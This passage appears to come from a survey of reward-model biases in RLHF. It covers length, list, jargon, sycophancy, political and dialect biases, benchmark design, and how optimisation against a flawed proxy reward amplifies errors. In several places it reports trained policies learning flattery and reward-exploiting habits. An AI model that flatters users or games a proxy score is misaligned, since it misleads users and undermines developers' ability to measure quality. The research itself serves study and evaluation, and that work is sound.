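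A single rewrite isn't enough to measure a feature's effect on the score, because GPT-4o also tidies up the text when told to change nothing else. Reber and colleagues demonstrate this by testing whether starting with a vowel affects a film review's score, which it should not. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

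RATE adds a second rewrite. GPT-4o takes the corrected version and makes it start with a vowel again. The result also scored −5.6, so the measured effect is zero, as it should be. For an answer that has the feature, the calculation is

effect = r(x, y″) − r(x, y′)

where y′ is the first rewrite, without the feature, and y″ is the second rewrite, which restores it. For an answer that lacks the feature, the first rewrite adds it, the second takes it away, and the subtraction runs the other way. RATE averages the effect over many answers. GPT-4o has tidied both versions in each comparison, so the effect of tidying cancels out. When the researchers added more typos to the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

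The proof that RATE works assumes that GPT-4o's incidental changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and that they affect the score by the same amount in both cases. The first assumption may well fail for length. GPT-4o has to add something to make an answer longer, and if it adds useful information, RATE will count the value of that information as an effect of length.

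Even so, RATE found much smaller effects of length on several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method. The test by Zhang and colleagues may have the same problem because they edited only one version in each pair, although bold type can be removed without changing anything else.

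RATE doesn't compare the reward model's scores with human judgments. If it finds that adding a list raises the score by half a point, that increase may match how much readers value the list.

### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) make that comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used double rewriting to produce pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness, or sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too much). In one pair, the specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says that it helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote decided the result.

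Four reward models trained on the same public data disagreed with the majority verdict of three people in 39.4% of cases on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Some of the disagreement must be noise, since another three people would sometimes have reached a different verdict.

Reward models matched human preferences much more closely for lists. They chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs.

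When tested for sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did overall, but they disagreed with the human majority on 41% of pairs. General-purpose language models used as judges picked the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer had a list, labellers had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, which is close to even. A reward model that learned only this rate would add log(0.544/0.456) = 0.18 points for jargon. That is enough for the answer with jargon to win every comparison in which nothing else differs, so a slight tendency in the labels can become a consistent one in the reward model's scores.

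People also liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs than in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is isolated than when it is mixed with others, as it is in ordinary answers. Labellers may have chosen jargon-heavy answers for some other merit.

### When people want the feature

One objection to this evidence is that people often want longer, better-organised or more eloquent answers. If so, a reward model should favour these features, and a correlation between a feature and the score does not prove an error. The results for lists support this objection, and Singhal and colleagues accept that longer answers may be more informative.

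Good prose is another supposed shortcut that people may actually want. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to tag the texts in HH-RLHF for 19 features. They treated helpfulness and harmlessness as the intended features and the other 17, including eloquence, as "spoiler features" that a reward model might learn by accident. They then used regression to estimate how many points each feature adds to a public reward model's score when the other features stay the same, a measure they call feature imprint.

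Harmlessness added 2.09 points to the reward, and eloquence added 0.81. A developer who wants good prose would welcome the reward for eloquence. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to a 69% chance that a person prefers the more eloquent text. The same reward model gave eloquence 1.40 points before it was trained on HH-RLHF, so training on that dataset's choices about helpfulness and harmlessness seems to have reduced this reward. These estimates depend on GPT-4 Turbo's tags, and the regression can't account for untagged features.

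SEAL also gives a reason to be careful with human labels. The reward model's rankings differed from them on 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's tags supported the human choice on only 34% of the pairs where the rankings differed from the labels both before and after training on the dataset, compared with 86% of those where they matched both times. Revel and colleagues add that the two texts in a pair were often impossible to tell apart. Some of the reward model's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes or guesses by labellers, although GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could also share a bias.

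Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tested whether a few readable features could stand in for a whole reward model. For open-ended questions, they trained a policy on this formula:

reward = (words / 100) × (distinct three-word sequences / all three-word sequences) × relevance to the question

The middle term of the reward penalises repetition. For questions with a definite answer, such as how many films there are in a series, the reward omits length and uses similarity to a reference answer instead of relevance to the question.

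They then checked whether training on the formula also raised the scores from a strong reward model. With length alone, those scores rose for the first thousand training steps and then fell, whereas with the full formula they kept rising. Singhal and colleagues had trained for at most 400 steps, which may explain why length seemed sufficient in their experiments.

On one benchmark, the policy's win rate was 15.9% before training, 23.4% after training on the formula and 29.1% after training on the strong reward model. On another, the figures were 50%, 76.9% and 79.4%. The formula produced 57% of the strong reward model's improvement on the first benchmark and 91% on the second, without any human preference data. Readers want relevant answers that don't repeat themselves, so much of this improvement may be real. But the formula doesn't measure fairness, and its only measure of good prose is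 the absence of repetition. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, so the results show that these features raise scores from another model, which may share the same shortcuts.

A reward model can learn to favour a feature even when the labellers were clearly instructed against it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward model to readable features, using preferences from language models that followed the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude, which discourages sycophancy. Sycophancy still earned a positive weight with preferences from Gemma, though its weight was near zero with Qwen and negative with GPT-OSS.

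Without such a written standard, the best test is to ask people about the same pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. The result still depends on who is asked. Kim and Seo cite research in which crowd workers often judged answers by surface properties, while experts paid more attention to factual accuracy and completeness.

### Political leanings

A reward model can learn a political slant in the same way it learns a preference for lists. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. Three public reward models, all trained on ordinary preference data, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The larger models leaned further left, but they also differed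 in their training data, so size may not be the cause.

The researchers next trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. These models are close to attribute classifiers for truth. The researchers used three model sizes and four datasets, which covered scientific facts, facts about people and things from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. Eleven of the twelve combinations of model size and dataset leaned left.

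Fulay and colleagues tried to rule out two explanations for the reward models' left lean. The first was political content in the training data, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They removed what they found before training. The second was that the true statements were worded like left-leaning ones, which they tested with a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. That model showed a similar lean on the everyday facts, so wording may explain the result there, but it didn't on the other three datasets, and the cause remains unknown.

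The political lean also varied by topic. Ordinary reward models favoured the left most strongly on climate change and animal rights, and slightly favoured the right on taxation. The truth-trained models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions, and favoured the right on taxation and the death penalty.

Accuracy may explain part of the lean. If the left-leaning statements about climate change are closer to the scientific evidence, a reward model trained on truth should score them higher. This explanation is less convincing for labour unions, where the disagreement is largely about values. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a left-leaning bias follows from the aims of alignment. The results on taxation are hard to reconcile with such a general rule.

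Fulay and colleagues didn't ask people which statements they prefer, so their study can't show whether the reward models exaggerate their labellers' views or merely reproduce them. The study also didn't include neutral statements. A reward model could score left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones but neutral ones above both, in which case training might still produce fair answers.

The policy's political lean can also depend on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tests six chat models, all of which lean left on standard questionnaires. Their answers moved to the right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. Scores for isolated statements can't show this shift.

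### Whose opinions earn higher scores

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compares seven public reward models with real survey answers. One of the datasets has 493 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, with answers from 60 groups of Americans. For each question, the reward model scores every possible answer, and a formula turns the scores into percentages:

share of answer c = e^r(q, c) / (sum of e^r over all the answers to question q)

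Elle then measured how closely these percentages match each group's answers. The reward models largely agreed on which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from people with strong political ideologies and from some religious groups.

This may not conflict with the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found, because they compare the scores of two opposed statements, while Elle compares the whole distribution of answers. A reward model that gave every answer nearly the same score would produce nearly equal percentages, so it would better match groups whose members disagree with one another than groups with firm, shared views. Some of Elle's ranking may reflect this effect rather than a political lean.

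The survey answers record what people believe, not which chatbot responses they prefer. Someone with firm views on gun control may still want a chatbot to discuss it evenhandedly.

Elle also tested for stereotypes. In one example, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of an explosion, and the question is who planted the bomb. Without more information, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Across the dataset, the reward model Beaver never favoured answers of that kind, while UltraRM did well. But in a second test, UltraRM scored stereotyped sentences higher than sentences that contradicted the stereotype. A reward model's results on one test of prejudice may therefore be a poor guide to its results on another. Describing a demographic group in the prompt, to steer the reward model towards that group's opinions, made almost no difference. Most of the data come from 2024, so newer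 reward models may behave differently.

### Dialect

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, studied how 17 reward models treat African American English, which they call African American Language. They took 1,843 pairs from RewardBench and used fixed rules of grammar and spelling to translate the prompts and answers into the dialect. On the translated pairs, the reward models picked the preferred answer four percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

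Small changes in wording could reverse a reward model's choice. Given the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly favoured the refusal. After translation changed the prompt to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model favoured an answer that gave a PIN.

All 17 models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. They scored answers in mainstream English higher even when the prompt was in African American English. Training a policy on these scores would push it towards mainstream English, whatever dialect the user writes in.

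The translation may have caused part of this result, because only one text in each pair was translated. RATE's second rewrite is meant to solve this problem. Students who spoke the dialect rated the naturalness of one of the two sets of rules at about 3 out of 5. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 texts that people had written in African American English, each paired with a human translation into mainstream English. Nine reward models scored the African American English version significantly higher, and six scored the mainstream version higher. Most of these texts were social media posts without a prompt, so they aren't a clean test either.

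Users may also prefer a chatbot that answers in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A reward model that favours mainstream answers might therefore match what many of these speakers want, but Mire and colleagues didn't collect such speakers' judgements of the answers in their own experiment.

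That reply doesn't apply to the four-point drop in accuracy, because both answers in each of those pairs were in the same dialect. If the translations preserved the meaning, as Mire and colleagues assume, the reward models were worse at recognising a helpful or safe answer once it was translated.

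## Testing a reward model on small differences

Developers can look for these errors before they train a policy. They give the reward model pairs of answers for which people have already picked the better one, and count how often the model scores that answer higher. But if most of the pairs contrast a good answer with a bad one, high accuracy gives little information about how the reward model handles a slight slant or stiff prose.

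### Designing the test

A test of one trait needs pairs of answers that differ only in that trait. To test for bias on gun control, an editor can take a fair answer and write three worse versions. One uses a single loaded term, one leaves out the other side's best argument, and one dismisses that side. The editor should write versions that slant left and versions that slant right, and the developer should report the results for each direction separately. A reward model that always scores left-leaning text higher would rank the fair answer above every right-leaning version but below every left-leaning one. Its accuracy would be 50% on a balanced test, but 80% on a test where four out of five versions lean right.

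Pairs that differ only in the quality of the prose are harder to make, because better prose is often also more specific. Reber and colleagues showed that language models also tidy up other features of a text when they rewrite it. A person should therefore check that both versions make the same claims.

Human readers should judge how large each difference is, because the number of changed words is a poor guide. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one word makes an answer wrong. The correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says quantum entanglement. A public reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47, which under the Bradley–Terry formula gives the correct answer a barely above 50% chance of being preferred. The model scored a longer version of the wrong answer higher than both, at 4.66.

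Several people should judge each pair, so that the developer can compare the reward model's accuracy with the rate at which people agree. Suppose every reader independently picks the better answer with probability p. Two readers then agree with probability

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose readers share a standard, make independent mistakes, and each pick the better response 75% of the time. Two readers then agree 62.5% of the time. A perfect reward model would match one reader's choices 75% of the time, and the majority choice of three readers about 84% of the time. An accuracy of 75% on single labels could therefore be the highest possible, even though it is above the rate of human agreement. If readers instead have opposing preferences, no single score can match them all.

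If nine readers in ten prefer the same answer in each of a set of subtle pairs, a reward model that gets 55% of the pairs right is missing a difference that people can see. If readers split almost evenly, 55% may be close to the best possible result. Agreement doesn't measure the size of a difference, so it also helps to ask readers how much better the preferred answer is.

### Two calculations

Suppose that 80% of the pairs in a test are easy and 20% are subtle. A reward model gets 98% of the easy pairs and 55% of the subtle ones right, so its overall accuracy is

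0.80 × 98% + 0.20 × 55% = 89.4%

A reward model that guessed at random on every subtle pair would still reach 88.4% overall accuracy. Another model that got 95% of the easy pairs and 67% of the subtle ones right would reach 89.4%, only one point higher, but it would be much better for improving a policy that already avoids obvious mistakes. Developers can only see this advantage if they report accuracy for each size of difference.

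Subtle pairs are expensive to collect, so there are often too few of them. If a reward model gets 60% of 200 subtle pairs right, the margin of error for a 95% interval is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200) = 0.068

or about 7 points either way. The true accuracy is probably between 53% and 67%. The model is likely to be better than guessing, but the test can't distinguish a true accuracy of 55% from one of 65%. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,000 pairs. If the developer divides the 200 pairs among ten topics, the margin for each topic is about 21 points. The formula also treats the pairs as independent, so several edits of the same answer count for less than the same number of unrelated pairs.

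### Subtle errors against polished style

Many older tests paired an answer from a strong language model with one from a weak model, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, the same model usually wrote both answers. For the chat questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then a version with factual errors, and people checked both. RM-Bench also covers mathematics, code and safety.

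GPT-4o then produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings, lists and other formatting. Comparing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per question. "Easy" accuracy covers the three comparisons in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" the three in which the styles match, and "hard" the three in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the models Liu and colleagues tested in 2024.

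| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork had the highest average accuracy of the nearly 40 models in the study, at 70.1%, but it did worse than chance when the wrong answer was more elaborate. SOLAR, a chat model used here as a reward model, shows the opposite pattern. Its high score on these hard comparisons seems to come partly from a tendency to score plainer answers higher, which lowers its accuracy on the easy ones.

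Newer models do better. In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter generative judge that lists the differences between two answers, marks each as material or immaterial, and turns the material ones into criteria. The judge scored 76.1% on RM-Bench overall and 73.1% on the chat questions.

However, RM-Bench treats style only as a distraction. A reward model that ignored style could get a perfect score, but it couldn't teach a policy to write well. The training data for Chen and colleagues' judge also mark most stylistic differences as immaterial unless the prompt asks for a particular style. RM-Bench measures whether a reward model prefers a polished response with an error to a plainer correct one, so a developer who also wants good prose needs a separate test for it.

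### Benchmarks of general quality

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time, instead of the 50% expected with two answers. The best model in the paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on recognising answers that stay on topic, but only 66.3% on recognising answers that follow precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u".

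None of the six parts of RewardBench 2 measures political slant or the quality of prose, but the design of one could be adapted to do so. Its questions have several equally good answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow." The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the correct ones. A developer could test neutrality in the same way, using several fair answers in different wording and several slanted ones. A reward model that scores one fair wording far above another would push the policy towards that wording for no good reason.

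*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. It has 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 ordinary users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. It also has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, which a program can mark as right or wrong.

Frick and colleagues report results for the harder prompts in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of the project. The best reward model matched 66.6% of people's choices, and a group of language-model judges matched 68.6%. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, as its name suggests, chooses by length, matched 59.8%, outperforming five of the reward models. On the questions with checkable answers, it did worse than chance, at 46%. Such a baseline takes little compute, and without it an accuracy of 59% might look like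 a modest ability to judge quality.

Each comparison in the human data comes from a single user, so some of the remaining third must come from disagreement among people, which no reward model could predict from the text alone.

### Tests of personal taste

A reward model can also fail a test because it lacks information. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) uses 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. People rated how well each answer met the user's wishes on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was about 4.9 for answers that followed the list and 1.5 for answers that avoided it. Both kinds were accurate and relevant, although the answers that avoided the list scored a few tenths lower on general quality.

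The best judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. When given the user's list, it chose correctly in 98% to 99%, so it could apply the user's standard when given it. The main test withholds all information about the user, so the lower figure mostly measures how much individual wishes overlap with general taste. A developer who finds low accuracy on subtle political pairs could run the same check by giving a generative judge the labellers' definition of neutrality.

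Ma and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on features such as the frequency of common function words. The classifiers picked the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that style reveals little about which answer is preferred. But several of the reward models were only a few percentage points more accurate, so style may account for some of their accuracy.

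### A benchmark for good writing

WritingPreferenceBench comes closest to testing whether a reward model can recognise good prose. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted pairs of texts without obvious faults, so that the two texts in each pair would differ only in writing quality.

Two creative-writing instructors drafted tasks in 51 categories, from poems and fantasy stories to product manuals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the drafts into full prompts. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then graded the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means creative and fit for publication. The researchers kept a pair of answers if at least two of three annotators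 favoured the same one, the grades differed by at least one point, and the lengths were similar. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of all seven reward models in the study. "Scalar" marks ordinary reward models, and "generative" marks generative judges.

| Model | Type | English | Chinese | Lowest and highest English genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
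| AceMath-7B | scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 | 21.7–59.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 | 44.8–78.3 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 | 41.4–65.2 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 | 21.7–59.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | generative | 56.8 | 50.3 | 37.9–64.8 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | generative | 62.5 | 62.6 | 52.2–71.3 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | generative | 81.8 | 73.3 | 65.5–92.0 |

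Over both languages, the scalar models average 52.7%, which is close to guessing, and the three generative models average about 64.6%. Ying and colleagues contrast the 52.7% with 81.8% for generative models, but 81.8% is the best generative model's result in English.

The comparison between the two types is also imperfect. AceMath was built to judge mathematics, and its English results are identical to Skywork-Gemma's in all but one genre. This overlap may be an error in the table. RM-Mistral, a scalar model, matched the larger DeepSeek-based judge on English. With 1,200 pairs, RM-Mistral's margin of error is under 3 points, so its score of 62.6% is clearly better than guessing.

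Writing out the reasoning can't fully explain the best result either. Ying and colleagues also asked 14 general-purpose language models to choose the better text, and the models were right 53.9% of the time on average. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 48.1% on English. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The two 7-billion-parameter generative judges both write out their reasoning, but their English scores differ by 25 points. Their starting models and training probably matter more than the format of their output.

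Some of the spread between genres is noise. AceMath got 18.2% of the Chinese poetry pairs right, but that genre seems to contain only about 11 pairs, so 18.2% means two correct answers. A model that guessed at random would score at least this far from 50%, in either direction, about 6.5% of the time, so one or two of the study's 21 models could be expected to do so by chance. The fiction results are more reliable because fiction covers 15 of the 51 categories. AceMath got 33.9% of the English fiction pairs right and RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B got 89.6%, a gap too large to explain by chance.

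The labels reflect more than style, because annotators also considered whether a text followed the prompt, had a sound structure, offered specific content and, in non-fiction, got the facts right. The filter removed only clear failures on these points, so smaller ones may have influenced the grades. The preferred English texts were also longer, averaging 1,450 words against 840 for the others. Most of that gap came from a few very long texts, and the medians were closer, at 962 and 792.

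Some models may have done worse than chance because the annotators' guidelines assign a low grade to texts that follow a rigid template, for example by starting every paragraph with a subheading. Many reward models favour headings and lists, as the previous section described, so they would tend to choose the text that these annotators marked down.

The differences also aren't small, since the preferred English texts had an average grade of 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, on a scale that only goes up to 3. If the grades are reliable, most scalar models failed to detect differences that trained readers considered large, which is worse than we would expect from the argument about small differences. But Ying and colleagues don't report a rate of agreement among annotators. When three people each prefer one of two texts, at least two of them must agree, so requiring a majority removes few doubtful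 pairs. Requiring a score gap removes more of them, but it doesn't show how often a fourth reader would make the same choice.

### From test accuracy to a trained policy

Even a well-designed test of a reward model only loosely predicts how the trained policy will behave. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls the underlying problem objective mismatch. Developers train the reward model to predict choices in a dataset, train the policy to raise its score, and then evaluate the policy by some other measure. Nothing in the method guarantees that progress at one stage carries over to the next, though developers often assume it does. Lambert and Calandra also report that reward models often reach only 60% to 75% accuracy on held-out choices, which leaves many errors that a policy could exploit.

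Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the result. They needed a true standard that they could compute, so they used reward models in place of people. They trained ten, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the true standard while the other nine served as proxies. For each combination they compared a policy trained on the proxy with one trained directly on the standard:

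share of the possible gain = (J(proxy policy) − J(start)) / (J(ideal policy) − J(start))

Here J is a policy's average score under the true standard. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. More accurate proxies usually gave better policies, but proxies with similar accuracy could give quite different ones.

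Accuracy would be a better guide if a reward model's errors were random. Suppose that its score is the true score plus independent noise, and that both follow a bell curve. If a is its accuracy on random pairs, the share of any gain in score that reflects a real improvement is

real share = cos²(180° × (1 − a))

About 90% of the gain is real at 90% accuracy, half at 75%, about a tenth at 60%, and only 2% at 55%. Wen and colleagues computed the same curve numerically and found that many of their best-of-n results did not fit it. In some cases the true score fell as selection became stronger, which this kind of noise cannot cause. A policy can repeatedly exploit a systematic error, such as a reward model scoring lists too highly.

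Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are, although Razin and colleagues proved that small gaps slow training. It counts every mistake equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that some mistakes are harmless and others even help training. The paper's modified versions of accuracy account for how harmful each mistake is. They usually predict the trained policy's performance better, though sometimes still weakly. *R-Align* (2026) compares training runs that used two generative judges with similar benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

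How well a benchmark score predicts results also depends on how a developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and results on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. When they used 17 reward models in PPO training, those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some of the top scorers barely helped because they and the policy came from different starting models. A developer should therefore apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to the policy's own starting model, instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

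These results mostly concern tasks with checkable answers, and there is less evidence about style. In a test of only four reward models, Liu and colleagues found that those with higher accuracy on the hard chat comparisons in RM-Bench trained policies that relied less on length and formatting to win comparisons. Ma and colleagues tested six reward models. The rank correlation between accuracy on their personal questions and the quality of the trained policy was 0.37, which is compatible with no relationship in so small a sample. A reward model that got only 49% to 59% of their pairs right trained the second-best policy.

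### What predicts the policy better

Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test, because people judged the final policies. The researchers used nine reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's choices with DPO. Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting policies in 12,190 votes. Five of the nine did better than the original model, and the other four did slightly worse, within the margin of error.

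Accuracy on individual human choices predicted these results best, while agreement with people about the overall ranking of chatbots barely predicted them. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked 20 chatbots on the harder prompts almost exactly as people did, yet it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and its policy was among the four that failed to improve. Errors on single pairs can cancel out when a developer averages over thousands of answers, but the policy learns from each answer separately.

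A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the quality of the policy trained with it better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.96, and the researchers tried many measures before they found it. Still, the result is a reason to report the worst category alongside the average. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) also supports reporting results separately, since scores on its six tests of different traits correlated strongly with the quality of the trained policies.

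Wen and colleagues found that the most informative pairs for PPO set a very good answer against a middling one, whereas those for best-of-n set a middling answer against a poor one. PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers, so the reward model's ability to separate good from very good matters more. This is a reason to test subtle pairs before a long training run. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to as much as 0.69. Changing the test prompts lowered it, so they should resemble the prompts that the policy will face. Drawing the test answers from the policy itself did not consistently help.

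Developers who care about prose or fairness can also run a small trial before training. They use the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers from the starting model, then ask readers to compare each pick with a randomly drawn answer, without knowing which is which. If readers don't prefer the picks, training on the same scores is unlikely to produce better writing. If they do, developers still have to repeat the comparison during training, because the policy will start to write answers the trial didn't include. For a related reason, discussed later, passing a fixed set of test pairs can't prove that a repair to a reward model has worked.

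## What happens when a model is optimised against the reward

A scoring error that looks negligible on a test set can change how a trained policy writes. The first section described the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. As a formula, it is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

### How half a point becomes a habit

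Suppose a stock phrase appears in 1% of the starting model's answers, and the reward model wrongly gives each of those answers 0.5 extra points. This is a modest error, since under the Bradley–Terry formula it predicts that 62% of people would choose an answer with the phrase over an otherwise equal answer. But with β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^(0.5/0.1), or about 148. Odds of 1 to 99 become about 1.5 to 1, so the phrase appears in 60% of answers.

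A larger β suppresses the phrase, but it also suppresses real improvements. The table adds two such improvements, each found in 10% of the starting model's answers. A clearer explanation earns 1 point, and better prose earns 0.05, as in the gun-control example. The calculation assumes the three features occur independently.

| β | Stock phrase (+0.5) | Clearer explanation (+1) | Better prose (+0.05) |
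|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 23% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 45% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 11% | 94% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 60% | nearly 100% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | nearly 100% | 23% |

With β at 0.2, the policy explains clearly in nearly every answer and uses the phrase in one out of nine. No value of β makes good prose common while keeping the phrase rare, because the phrase gets ten times as much reward as good prose. When good prose reaches 23% of answers, the phrase is already in almost all of them.

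Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for how much any trait spreads, whether it is a phrase, flattery or a political slant:

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

At the start, a share p of answers has the trait. The average of e^(r/β) is m₁ among answers with the trait and m₀ among those without it, and a few very high scores can dominate either average. For example, suppose every fair answer scores 0.1, while slanted answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 1. Slanted answers then score lower on average. But with β at 0.1, m₁ is about 221 and m₀ about 2.7, so a slant that began in 10% of answers ends up in 90%.

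Best-of-n amplifies the stock phrase less because it can only return an answer it has sampled. With 16 samples, at least one contains the phrase 15% of the time, so the phrase can appear in at most 15% of the returned answers.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Stronger optimisation can raise the reward while making the answers worse. Suppose the clearer explanation is worth one point to readers, the same as in the reward model's score, but readers would take off half a point for the stock phrase because it irritates them. If we ignore prose, the answers' average value to readers rises from about 0.1 before training to 0.89 with β at 0.2, then falls to 0.70 at 0.1 and 0.50 at 0.05. Across the same three values of β, the average reward rises from 1.0 to 1.3 to 1.5.

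Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in real language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's answers.

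The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score continued to climb. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves describe the gain R in the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how fast the score improves at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b. Since the KL divergence is d squared, the gain reaches zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the factor is e², or about 7.4.

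The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000. The curve still fitted well when they tested it at values up to 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score the policy reached at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

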